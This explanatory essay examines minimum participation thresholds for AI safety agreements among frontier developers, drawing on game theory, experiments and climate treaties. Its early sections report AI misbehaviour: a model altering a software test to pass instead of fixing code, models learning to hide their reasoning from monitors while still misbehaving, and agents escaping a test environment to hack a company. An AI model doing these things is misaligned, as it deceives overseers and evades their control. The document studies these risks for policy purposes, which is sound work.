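# Minimum participation thresholds and non-signatory developers in AI safety agreements

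## What a participation threshold is and why developers want one

A participation threshold is a condition that keeps an agreement from binding anyone until enough parties, or particular ones, have joined. Treaties between states often contain one, usually in the article that sets when the treaty takes effect. In an AI safety agreement, the parties would be developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models. They would agree to train, test or release models in a way that lowers risk but takes more money or time, or makes the models less capable. Much of the difficulty in drafting such an agreement comes from what non-signatories, the developers that stay out, can do to the signatories.

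### An example: leaving the reasoning ungraded

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before answering. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Staff or a second AI model can monitor it and step in when it contains a plan to cheat or do harm. Delaney, Guest and Araujo's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a model that wrote that it meant to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test instead of fixing the code.

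Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. If the score also drops when the model's reasoning contains bad intentions, the model can raise it by giving up the bad behaviour or by leaving out the sentences that reveal it. OpenAI's researchers saw the latter happen, and the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that models under direct pressure against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and go on misbehaving.

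The safety practice is to avoid scoring a model's reasoning during training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a version of this in its *Issue Brief* (2026), which says that "all else equal", developers should prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice". The Forum adds that other considerations may override this. One is process supervision, in which trainers score the steps as well as the result, and which might itself improve safety.

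It is uncertain how much developers lose by not grading a model's reasoning. Some of the loss is staff time spent avoiding mistakes. OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning, yet *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company did so by accident in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates that a reasonably reliable check would take a couple of person-weeks, which is trivial for a company of that size. The bigger loss is whatever capability or polish the developer could have gained by grading the reasoning. Ungraded reasoning also needs filtering before customers see it.

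Delaney and colleagues call the developer's overall cost of keeping reasoning readable, set against the benefit to society, the "monitorability tax". It covers more than grading. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. The choice of architecture could add far more to the tax. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which "looped" designs, which do part of their reasoning without writing it down, matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of Delaney's team still listed the size of the tax as an open question for technical researchers. If the tax is close to zero, a developer has no reason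 to wait for its rivals, so a threshold is unnecessary.

### Why one developer hesitates

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) argue that most frontier developers seem to value readable reasoning, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will do the same. As an invented example, suppose four developers are deciding whether to adopt the practice. Each adopter loses 3 units, but its adoption improves safety by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the four. A developer that adopts alone loses 3 and gains 1. If all four adopt, each loses 3 and gains 4, so everyone is 1 unit better off than if nobody had. But a developer that stays out while the other three adopt gains 3 and loses nothing. That developer is free riding, meaning it benefits from the others' adoption without adopting the practice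 itself. If all four try to do this, nobody adopts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome in the race between AI companies, where all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer and end up in much the same relative positions.

Free riding would be a problem even if developers did not compete. Competition also causes leakage, the shift of customers, talent or risky development from signatories to non-signatories. Leakage puts developers that adopt the practice at a greater disadvantage. It also reduces the practice's benefit, because if customers move to a developer that grades its models' reasoning, more of the world's AI work runs on models whose reasoning nobody can trust.

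Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two motives for a different kind of restraint, slower development. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend this to 69 months. Each lab races partly because it bears only a share of the danger its speed adds (free riding) and partly because arriving first wins a commercial prize. The prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and for 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. I would not rely on the exact shares, because they are averages over two orders of calculation, the inputs come from a scenario, and the pull of the prize was fitted so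 that labs race at an assumed speed. Still, it is plausible, and important to a drafter, that a developer may refuse to go first mainly because it fears losing ground, and only secondarily because it hopes to benefit from others' restraint. In the same model, when one lab slows down by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way.

Some behavioural evidence is consistent with this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants based their choices on what their opponent had done before, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Behaviour in a stylised game is weak evidence of how company boards would act, but if the pattern holds, trailing developers have the most reason to stay outside an agreement.

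Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for this situation. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting even when it is certain that the other will cooperate. Davies and Bearman describe a milder problem, in which a developer would adopt the practice once it had assurance that others would too. Which description fits probably varies by company. OpenAI has its own reason to want readable reasoning. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said that its monitoring of their reasoning would likely have caught them had it been running. According to the Alignment Forum post, Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, so it had less to lose by being careless with it.

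Even a developer with its own reasons to keep a model's reasoning legible may compromise on it. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Before the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that the company limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide standard.

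A conditional commitment is the natural response to all this: a promise to adopt a practice if specified others adopt it too.

### What the companies' own employees wrote

In late July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signers. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need the option to buy time. But each company and country, they wrote, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing development deliberately. The statement had 1,324 signers in early August (Willison, 2026) and nearly 1,400 in mid-September (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

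The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, as well as junior staff. These leaders help decide how fast their companies move, so their account of the competitive pressure deserves weight. It also deserves some suspicion, because such pressure is a convenient excuse for an executive. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) observed that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that the industry proposals, including Amodei's later one, depend on mutual collaboration.

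The statement concerns speed, commits no company to anything, and leaves open how many rivals would have to join before anyone slowed. Two of the personal comments beside it address the drafter's problem more directly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A conditional commitment is hard to offer without common knowledge, which means that each developer knows the others see the need and knows that they know it too.

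### Three ways to write the promise

A *signature pledge* binds each developer from the day it signs, whatever other developers do. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one example, the voluntary accord that six American companies signed in September 2026. Such a pledge is quick to conclude, but early signatories bear the burden of complying while their rivals remain free, so a drafter who wants signatures will be tempted to weaken the text until it requires little of signatories. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's "all else equal" wording lets a developer grade its models' reasoning for what it considers a good reason without breaking the commitment.

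A *reciprocal pledge* binds each signatory only while named rivals comply. For example, OpenAI might promise to leave reasoning ungraded for as long as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do the same. This protects a signatory against losing ground to the rivals it named, but not to anyone else. The pledge must be worded carefully, because if each company waits for the others to comply first, none will start. Breaches are a worse problem. Under a strict reciprocal pledge, the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would each have released the other companies, even though OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its own case and readers of the Alignment Forum post disagreed about whether Anthropic's error affected training. OpenAI found its accidents only with a new automated system, so rivals were unlikely to notice them from outside. A workable pledge would have to forgive small breaches and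 give signatories some way to detect large ones.

A *threshold agreement* binds nobody until the participation threshold is met. If the threshold in the four-developer example is four, a developer that refuses to join gets 0 instead of the 3 units it would get without a threshold, because the other three do nothing unless it joins. If it joins, it gets 1. Each of the four is now a pivotal member, one whose exit would take the agreement below its threshold, which removes the temptation to free ride. Signing early is also safe, since a signatory has no obligations until the rest sign.

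Unlike a reciprocal pledge, which depends on how other developers behave, the threshold depends on which developers have joined. Once the agreement is in force, a breach by one signatory does not release the others unless the drafter adds a clause saying so, and many drafters would want one.

The drawback of this protection is that one refusal can keep the agreement from binding anyone. That would be a real loss in the reasoning example, because some developers already try to follow the practice, and an agreement that never took effect could give them an excuse to stop. Partial membership would still be useful here, because each signatory's own models would stay readable even if other developers didn't join. But Leicht thinks partial membership would do little for restraint on speed, because if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk".

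### Who would have to join

The US closed-model companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sell access to their best models and keep the trained parameters private. They are the easiest to bring into an agreement about reasoning because they already publish some evidence about their models' reasoning. Davies and Bearman audited the three against five indicators of monitorability and found that none reported all five, but at least one company had reported each indicator.

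Open-weight releasers publish models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI did this with its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 and put no direct optimisation pressure on their reasoning, so a developer can avoid such pressure and still release its weights. However, anyone who downloads such a model can train it further and has made no commitment to avoid that pressure.

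Many Chinese firms also release open-weight models; DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for example, have both published the weights of leading models. Axios reported that US labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. The Chinese government, which these firms answer to, has so far rejected American calls to slow down, and its foreign ministry called them "fearmongering". Singer thinks that position may change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

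New entrants can fall into any of these groups. Employees of Thinking Machines and Inherent signed the July statement, as did Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Companies that do not yet exist are harder to deal with, because they cannot be named in a reciprocal pledge and will not be counted in a threshold based on today's developers.

### The drafter's decisions, in order

1. How high to set the threshold. If it is low, signatories are bound while serious rivals remain outside. If it is high, a single developer can block everyone.
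2. What to count towards it. Four small companies and four leading ones are the same number of signatures, with very different effects on leakage.
3. What existing pledges already provide. A new agreement achieves little if it collects signatures for things developers have promised before.
4. What signatories owe while others stay outside. They might owe the full practice, a cheaper version of it, or the full practice with a right to suspend it if a non-signatory pulls ahead.
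5. How to bring outsiders in, whether by making membership worth more or by making it costlier to stay out.

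## How high to set the threshold

In the four-developer example, developers benefited from adopting the safety practice only if all four adopted it, so four was the only threshold that made sense. With more developers, several thresholds would leave the signatories better off, and the drafter has to choose one. Economists have studied this choice for environmental treaties since the early 1990s, and their simplest model fits companies about as well as it fits countries.

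### Who joins when there is no threshold

Suppose there are N developers. Each developer that adopts the practice loses c and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit b. If m developers adopt, each adopter gets mb − c and each outsider gets mb. The difficult cases are those in which b < c < Nb. In these cases a developer that adopts alone is worse off, because b < c, but all developers would be better off if everyone adopted than if nobody did, because c < Nb.

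Suppose there are eight developers, with b = 1 and c = 3.5. A group of m developers gains by acting together only if mb is greater than c, so it needs more than c/b members. Here c/b is 3.5, so the group needs at least four. Three adopters would each lose 0.5, while four would each gain 0.5.

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, assumed that members decide together whether to act, and act only if they gain as a group. If one of four members then leaves, the other three stop, because they would lose by carrying on. The developer that left gets 0 instead of 0.5, so it would rather stay. With four members, an outsider gets 4 and would get only 1.5 by joining as the fifth, so it stays out.

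A coalition of five fails the internal test because a member that leaves raises its payoff from 1.5 to 4, as the remaining four keep the practice. Coalitions of six, seven and eight fail for the same reason. So without a threshold, four developers adopt the practice and earn 0.5 each, while the other four earn 4 each without adopting it.

Barrett proved that the stable number of members is always the smallest whole number above c/b. So the more a practice is worth, the fewer developers adopt it, because a small group gains enough to carry on by itself and everyone else can leave the work to that group. If b were 0.5, all eight developers would join, although full adoption would gain them only 4 units in total. If b were 1.5, full adoption would gain them 68 units, but only three would join. In Barrett's own extreme case, all 150 countries cooperate because the cost is 149 times the benefit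 and the agreement collapses if a single one leaves.

Barrett also noticed that while adopting is a prisoner's dilemma, joining is a game of chicken. Each developer would rather let others join, but would join itself if the coalition would otherwise be too small to act. If the eight developers decide one after another, the first four refuse and the last four have to join. McEvoy, an economist at Appalachian State University, points out that this should produce a rush to be among the first to opt out. An AI developer could opt out by announcing early, and as publicly as possible, that it will never sign.

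### What a threshold changes

Now suppose the agreement binds nobody until six developers have joined. With six members, each member gets 2.5 and each of the two outsiders gets 6. If a member left, the agreement would no longer be in force and that member would get 0, so all six stay. An outsider that joined as the seventh member would get only 3.5, so both stay out. A coalition of seven would shrink to six for the same reason, since the agreement would remain in force after one member left.

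In this model, any threshold from four to eight brings in exactly as many members as it requires. A threshold below four makes no difference, because a group that small would lose by acting.

| Threshold | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.81 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 3.38 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.94 |
| 8 | 4.5 | – | 4.5 |

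Even developers that mean to stay out should want a threshold above four, because an outsider gets 4 when four others adopt and 6 when six do. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) uses a similar model to explain why all the countries in a negotiation often agree on a threshold even though some do not intend to sign. A developer that supports a threshold may therefore still not intend to join.

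How high each developer wants the threshold to be depends on what it expects its own role to be. Under a threshold of six, every developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, who are always better off than members by the full cost of the practice. But suppose no developer knows yet which role it will have, and each thinks it is as likely as any other to end up a member. Its chance of being a member is m/N, so its expected payoff is

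(m/N)(mb − c) + (1 − m/N)mb = m(b − c/N).

Since c is less than Nb, the term in brackets is positive and the expected payoff rises with every extra member. With the numbers above, the expected payoff is 0.5625m, which gives 3.375 for a threshold of six and 4.5 for a threshold of eight, so a developer in this position would vote for eight.

The argument is weaker once developers know their roles. A developer confident of being the only outsider under a threshold of seven expects a payoff of 7, and would argue against a threshold of eight. AI developers already know a good deal about their roles. For example, a company whose business depends on releasing model weights can predict that some practices would cost it more than they cost its rivals. It therefore helps to settle the threshold before companies announce whether they will join.

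### Competition raises the minimum

So far the example has left out leakage. Suppose each adopter loses an amount d to each outsider, and the outsider gains it. With m members, each member now gets

mb − c − (N − m)d,

and each outsider gets m(b + d). For a group to gain by acting, m has to be greater than (c + Nd)/(b + d).

Let d be 0.25. Four members would each get 4 − 3.5 − 1 = −0.5, so an agreement among four no longer benefits its members. Five members would each get 0.75, which makes five the new minimum. Under a threshold of six, members each get 2 and outsiders 7.5, so the advantage of staying outside grows from 3.5 to 5.5. Under a threshold of eight, there are no outsiders, and everyone still gets 4.5.

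Stronger competition raises the minimum further. It is six if d is 1 and seven if d is 2. Once d reaches 3.5, even seven members would gain nothing by acting while one rival stayed out, so only an agreement among all eight is worth having. The value of d for real developers is hard to estimate, and it surely differs between practices. A company may lose few customers by leaving a model's reasoning ungraded, but it could lose far more by slowing down. Gan found that impatience and the danger labs impose on one another cannot by themselves explain how fast racing labs go, and that the contest for the prize explains the rest, so d is probably not small for agreements to slow down.

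Competition does not change the average payoff, because whatever one developer loses another gains. A developer that did not know its role and cared only about its average payoff would therefore still vote for a threshold of eight. If it also feared ending up on the losing side, it would have another reason to do so.

The number of developers matters more when they compete. With no competition, four members are enough however many outsiders there are. With d at 0.25, going from eight developers to twelve raises the minimum from five to six, because each member has more outsiders to lose business to. Studies disagree on whether large numbers hurt. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), who studied thresholds for a climate treaty, found that having many countries may improve its prospects. In Gan's model of competing AI labs, adding labs raises the total risk in the calibrated cases. Gan's result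 is probably the better guide here, because developers compete for a prize and countries cutting emissions mostly do not.

This analysis assumes that each adopter adds the same amount of safety. If the danger depends mainly on the least careful developer, as it may for some open-weight releases, six adopters out of eight achieve much less safety than the table suggests.

### Models of AI races

The joining game has no race in it: nobody gets ahead, and nobody cheats after signing. Other researchers have modelled both.

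*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. A careful team spends resources on safety in every round, while a careless team skips this and moves faster (50 percent faster in the main runs) but may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent, teams learn to be careful without any agreement. If it is below about 33 percent, everyone is better off with the faster approach. Between those values, the teams would do best if both were careful, but they tend to end up rushing.

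The model then lets the teams make a commitment that takes effect only if both accept it, a threshold of two out of two. Punishment slows down a team that accepts and then cheats. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy successful strategies. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy was to sign, be careful if the other team also signed, rush if it did not, and punish cheats. At higher risks, most players were careful without signing. When punishing cheats also substantially harmed the punisher, some players signed and cheated.

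This supports conditional commitments, with two reservations. Han and colleagues left commitments among more than two players to future work, and with two players nobody can free ride on an agreement between others. Punishment is also easier in the model than in practice, since it is unclear how one AI company could slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one possibility.

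Conditional behaviour without a prior agreement did less well. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses the same race but adds players who begin carefully and then copy their rival's last move. Adding them did not make the outcome safer. This counts against a purely reciprocal pledge and in favour of an agreement in which developers settle the terms, and the penalties for breaking them, before they start.

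*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In its model, players race to deploy advanced AI even when they expect deployment to leave them worse off, because being second is worse still. This is a good objection to a pledge without a threshold. A threshold changes the payoff from refusing to join, because a developer that refuses gets nothing instead of a free ride. But it doesn't change the payoff from signing and then cheating, which may be the bigger temptation in a race for a large prize.

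The temptation to cheat depends on how far ahead a defector can get before the others respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the stability of an agreement between states depends mainly on how much defecting first raises a state's chance of winning the race. It predicts that agreements will be more stable if they make a large lead hard to build. For developers, this means a high threshold achieves little without a way to detect breaches quickly.

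Developers or governments might instead find restraint worthwhile whatever others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In the joining game, this would happen if the danger were so great that b exceeded c. Each developer would then adopt the practice on its own, and a threshold would only delay adoption.

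*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also offers some evidence about how people behave in such races. It paired participants for at least five rounds, in which a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They responded mainly to their opponent's last move, and those who began unsafely tended to continue that way. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the players had no agreement to join. But if people respond more to their rivals than to the danger, starting everyone's obligations on the same day, as a threshold does, should help.

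### When developers are unequal

Real developers differ in what they would gain from an agreement and in how much the others need them. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found that a threshold of full participation would be efficient, but that negotiations may not reach it. A country with bargaining power can hold out for a threshold that lets it free ride.

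The eight-developer example shows why the others might agree. Suppose one developer says it will accept no threshold above seven, and the others believe it. With a threshold of seven, the holdout stays out and gets 7, while the other seven get 3.5 each. They would get 4.5 each with a threshold of eight, but nothing if talks broke down. A developer is most able to do this if the others think it could leave the talks, and it may also be the developer whose participation matters most.

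*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) surveyed delegates to international climate negotiations and found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer high thresholds. Small AI companies might prefer them too, because a high threshold is their only protection against a large rival that wants to stay out.

Harstad's *Flexible Integration* examines when members of a club such as the European Union should be free to opt out of a joint policy. Opting out works better when members differ a lot and have little effect on one another. The best rule overall has two participation thresholds: a minimum needed for the policy to go ahead, and a higher mandatory level above which the remaining members must also take part. Developers cannot impose a mandatory level on a company that refuses to sign, but a government could, for example by making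 a practice compulsory once most of the industry had adopted it.

Black and colleagues found that the optimal threshold was reasonably robust to changes in circumstances. This matters because a threshold that depended closely on costs and benefits nobody can measure would be hard to set.

### Everyone gets a veto

With a threshold of eight, any one developer can stop the agreement. In the game, no developer would want to, because a veto would reduce its own payoff from 4.5 to 0. But a real company may refuse for reasons outside the game. Its government might forbid it to sign, its lawyers might advise against signing, or its chief executive might think the risk is exaggerated.

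Even a small chance that a developer will refuse any terms can change which threshold is best. Suppose each of the eight developers independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. There is then a 43 percent chance that all eight are willing to sign and a 96 percent chance that at least six are. Multiplying the chance of meeting each threshold by its average payoff in the table gives 1.94 for a threshold of eight, 3.20 for seven and 3.25 for six. Seven is still slightly better than eight when the chance of refusal is 2 percent, so requiring all eight to sign is best only if each developer is almost certain to be willing.

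These figures assume that refusals are independent and that d is zero. If refusals are correlated, for example because one government speaks for several companies, then with the same risk of refusal for each company, it is more likely that all eight are willing and also more likely that several refuse at once. Strong competition also favours a high threshold, since an agreement that leaves two rivals outside may not be worth having.

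Even a developer that wants the agreement can use a veto to bargain, refusing to sign until the others weaken the text or offer it something in return. With a threshold of seven out of eight, no single developer can block the agreement, so none can demand much for its signature.

In practice, lower thresholds may also reduce participation less than the joining game implies. In the game, nobody joins once the threshold has been met. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than they require, and suggests that their thresholds mainly coordinate countries that are willing to join anyway. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) similarly presents thresholds as a way to address uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. A threshold of five or six could get an agreement started and let others join later if most developers are willing to join and only want assurance that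 others will too. But if most would rather free ride, the agreement would stay at that size.

### Would the others really do nothing?

A threshold of eight depends on each developer believing that the agreement will fail without its signature. But if seven have signed and the eighth refuses, the seven could write a new agreement among themselves and earn 3.5 each instead of nothing. If the eighth developer expects this, it can refuse and collect 7. The seventh can then reason in the same way, because six would still gain by going ahead, and so on down to four. The reasoning stops at four because three developers would lose by acting.

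The main point of Barrett's paper is that the parties to an agreement can always meet again, so a threat is credible only if those who have to carry it out would not prefer, as a group, to drop it. For an agreement among all N developers, this requires N to be at most 1 + c/b. In the eight-developer example, 1 + c/b is 4.5, so the threat is not credible. In the earlier four-developer example, it was exactly 4, so the threat was only just credible.

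Members gain the least at the lowest workable threshold, but their threat to do nothing if too few join is completely believable, because no smaller group would want to go ahead. Each step above that threshold increases what members gain, but also what they would give up by carrying out the threat, which makes the threat less believable.

Competition makes the threat more believable. With one developer outside, seven adopters would each get 3.5 − d. If d is 0.25, they would still go ahead. If d is 3.5 or more, they would have no reason to, and the outsider would know it. A high threshold therefore suits practices that put adopters at a large disadvantage when a rival does not adopt them. A promise to slow down only if all the leading developers do is easy to believe, but a threat to begin grading models' reasoning because one rival refuses to stop is much less believable, particularly from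 a company like OpenAI, which has its own reasons to want that reasoning readable.

Companies have one advantage over states. Barrett notes that where cooperation between firms is legal, they can put it in a contract that courts will enforce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside frontier labs that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny, and calls on governments to create specific mechanisms for cooperation. Permission to cooperate would help with compliance, because a signatory that cheated could be sued. It would not by itself make the threat behind the threshold credible, because a contract cannot bind a developer that never signed it, and the seven that did sign can replace it by mutual consent. They would need to give someone else, perhaps a regulator, a say over amendments, so that lowering the threshold became slow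 and uncertain.

Barrett adds that in a richer setting than the basic game, members can threaten outsiders with other measures, such as trade restrictions, which may hurt the members less than giving up the practice themselves would.

### Thresholds in the laboratory

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, 2011) ran a game very close to the joining game with 72 participants, who played in fixed groups of six for 20 rounds. Each round, a player started with 10 units and could give them up to provide everyone in the group with a benefit, usually 4.5 units each. At that rate, contributors gain only if there are at least three of them.

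Each round had two stages. First, the players voted on a threshold from one to six. Everyone's current choice was visible to the group for 60 seconds, and the most popular number won. Then each player decided whether to join. They could see how many others had joined, refused or not yet chosen, so they knew when their own decision would determine whether the threshold was met. If enough players joined, the members contributed and the others kept their 10 units. Otherwise, nobody contributed.

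In half of the groups every contribution was useful, so the group did best if all six players joined. These groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players joined in 82 of those rounds. Some coalition formed in 85 percent of rounds, and players earned 87.5 percent of the maximum possible. Giving half of the players a somewhat larger benefit made no significant difference.

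The paper compares this with earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no threshold, in which players earned between 22 and 60.5 percent of the maximum. The lowest figure comes from *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), which confirmed the theory's prediction that few players would join when members had to act fully in the group's interest. Comparisons between separate experiments are rough, but this difference is large.

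In the other half of the groups, only the first three contributions were of any use, so the best outcome was for three players to join and three to free ride. The players had much more trouble in these groups. They chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, and the coalition failed to form in 31 of those. In 29 of the 31, a pivotal player refused to join.

Players who refused lost money by doing so. In the groups with equal benefits, a member of a three-player coalition ended the round with 13.5 units and an outsider with 23.5. If no coalition formed, everyone ended with 10. A pivotal player who refused therefore gave up 3.5 units and deprived each of the three would-be free riders of 13.5. In 18 of the 29 cases, the player who refused had voted for a threshold of three a minute or so earlier. McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. Such a player would be happy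 for three others to contribute, but would rather have no coalition than be one of the three. The same explanation fits the players' choice of a threshold of six in about a quarter of the rounds, even though half of the contributions would then be wasted. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so some players may also have refused to make others take a turn.

The results come from only 12 groups, six in each half of the experiment, so the percentages are less certain than 120 rounds would suggest. Still, the refusals are a reason to be cautious about thresholds that leave room for free riders. Even if a drafter showed that six signatories would each gain 2.5, one of them might refuse because two rivals outside the agreement would gain 6. A company's board may care less about fairness than a student does, but it has a commercial reason to object when rivals gain more than the company does.

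Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, directly compared thresholds they had set themselves. They put 196 participants, mostly students, into groups of four for ten rounds. Players decided simultaneously whether to join. A player ended the round with 20 units if nobody contributed and 32 if all four did. If three contributed fully, they got 24 each and an outsider who gave nothing got 44.

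Agreements formed in 57 percent of rounds in groups that needed all four players to join, and in 44 percent in groups that needed only three. The difference is not statistically significant, but the results don't support the idea that a lower threshold makes agreement easier. Players were less willing to join when three were enough, which cancelled out the advantage of needing fewer players. Average contributions were 13.6 units out of 20 when all four had to join and 9.3 when only three had to.

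Four people with identical interests and nothing to lose by signing still failed to reach unanimity 43 percent of the time. This may be partly because a player who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to join. McEvoy and colleagues' players did much better once they had chosen a threshold of six, perhaps because they had voted for it themselves and could watch one another sign. No experiment here isolates those two features, but developers could easily copy both by agreeing on the threshold jointly and publishing each signature as it arrives.

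Gerber and colleagues had a third set of groups try for unanimity first and, if that failed, play again with a threshold of three. This comes close to testing Barrett's worry, because everyone knew that one refusal would lead to a second attempt. All four players joined at the first attempt in about a third of rounds, compared with 57 percent when there was no second chance. After a failed first attempt, the second succeeded roughly 30 percent of the time, less often than when a threshold of three was the only rule. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players took the first failure as a sign that somebody intended to free ride.

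Overall, though, the second chance did little harm. Agreements formed in 53 percent of rounds, and average contributions were 12.4 units, not significantly below the 13.6 under strict unanimity. Drafters need not give up on a high threshold just because they cannot rule out a later, smaller agreement. But there is no sign that writing the fallback into the text would produce more agreements.

These players did not compete for customers, and all of them were able to sign. Lowering the threshold did not persuade those who chose not to join, but it might be necessary where a developer cannot join. The drafter could then require everyone else to sign. If two of the eight developers will never sign, a threshold of six makes each of the others pivotal, so none of them can free-ride. With d at 0.25, the six would earn 2 each. If d were above 1.25, they would lose by acting, and the drafter would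 have to reduce what the two outsiders can take from them before asking anyone to sign.

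## What the threshold should count

A threshold of six out of eight developers counts each one equally. If the two that stay outside are the largest, the six signatories may have less than half of the field's computing power. A drafter can instead require signatories to hold a minimum share of some total, such as computing power, name the developers that must join, or combine several tests. Governments have tried all of these in treaties.

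### Four treaty clauses

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, chose a simple count for its AI convention, which it opened for signature in September 2024. States that sign are not bound until they ratify. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, provided three of the five come from the Council's own members. In October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three.

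The convention therefore needs four more ratifications. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have signed and could supply them, although none is home to a leading AI developer. The number of ratifications shows how many states care enough to ratify, but it is a poor measure of whether those states matter to the problem. No single state can block a five-ratification threshold, so the delay probably reflects slow procedures or weak interest, which a different threshold would not have fixed.

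To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 percent of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 percent of those emissions, so its withdrawal in 2001 left 63.9 percent. Russia's share was 17.4 percent. Without Russia, the remaining countries could reach only 46.5 percent, so Russia could block the protocol by itself. After Australia (2.1 percent) also refused, Japan (8.5 percent) could block it too.

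Russia benefited from this. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, and in 2004 the EU agreed terms for its entry to the World Trade Organization, after which President Putin promised to speed up ratification. The Kyoto Protocol had the required 55 countries by May 2002 but took effect only in February 2005. By then Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level because Soviet industry had collapsed, so the clause, which counted 1990 emissions, gave Russia more weight than its current emissions would have.

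The Paris Agreement of December 2015 also required 55 countries and 55 percent of emissions, but it counted the whole world's emissions. Countries met both tests in under ten months, probably in part because Paris required less of its members, letting each set its own target. China had about 20 percent of the total and the United States 18, so the others could still have reached 62 percent if both had refused. Neither treaty initially gave any country a veto, but under Kyoto the largest country's refusal gave one to another country. A drafter should therefore work out who could block the agreement if the biggest developer refuses to join. AI has so few leading developers that its situation looks more like Kyoto's than Paris's.

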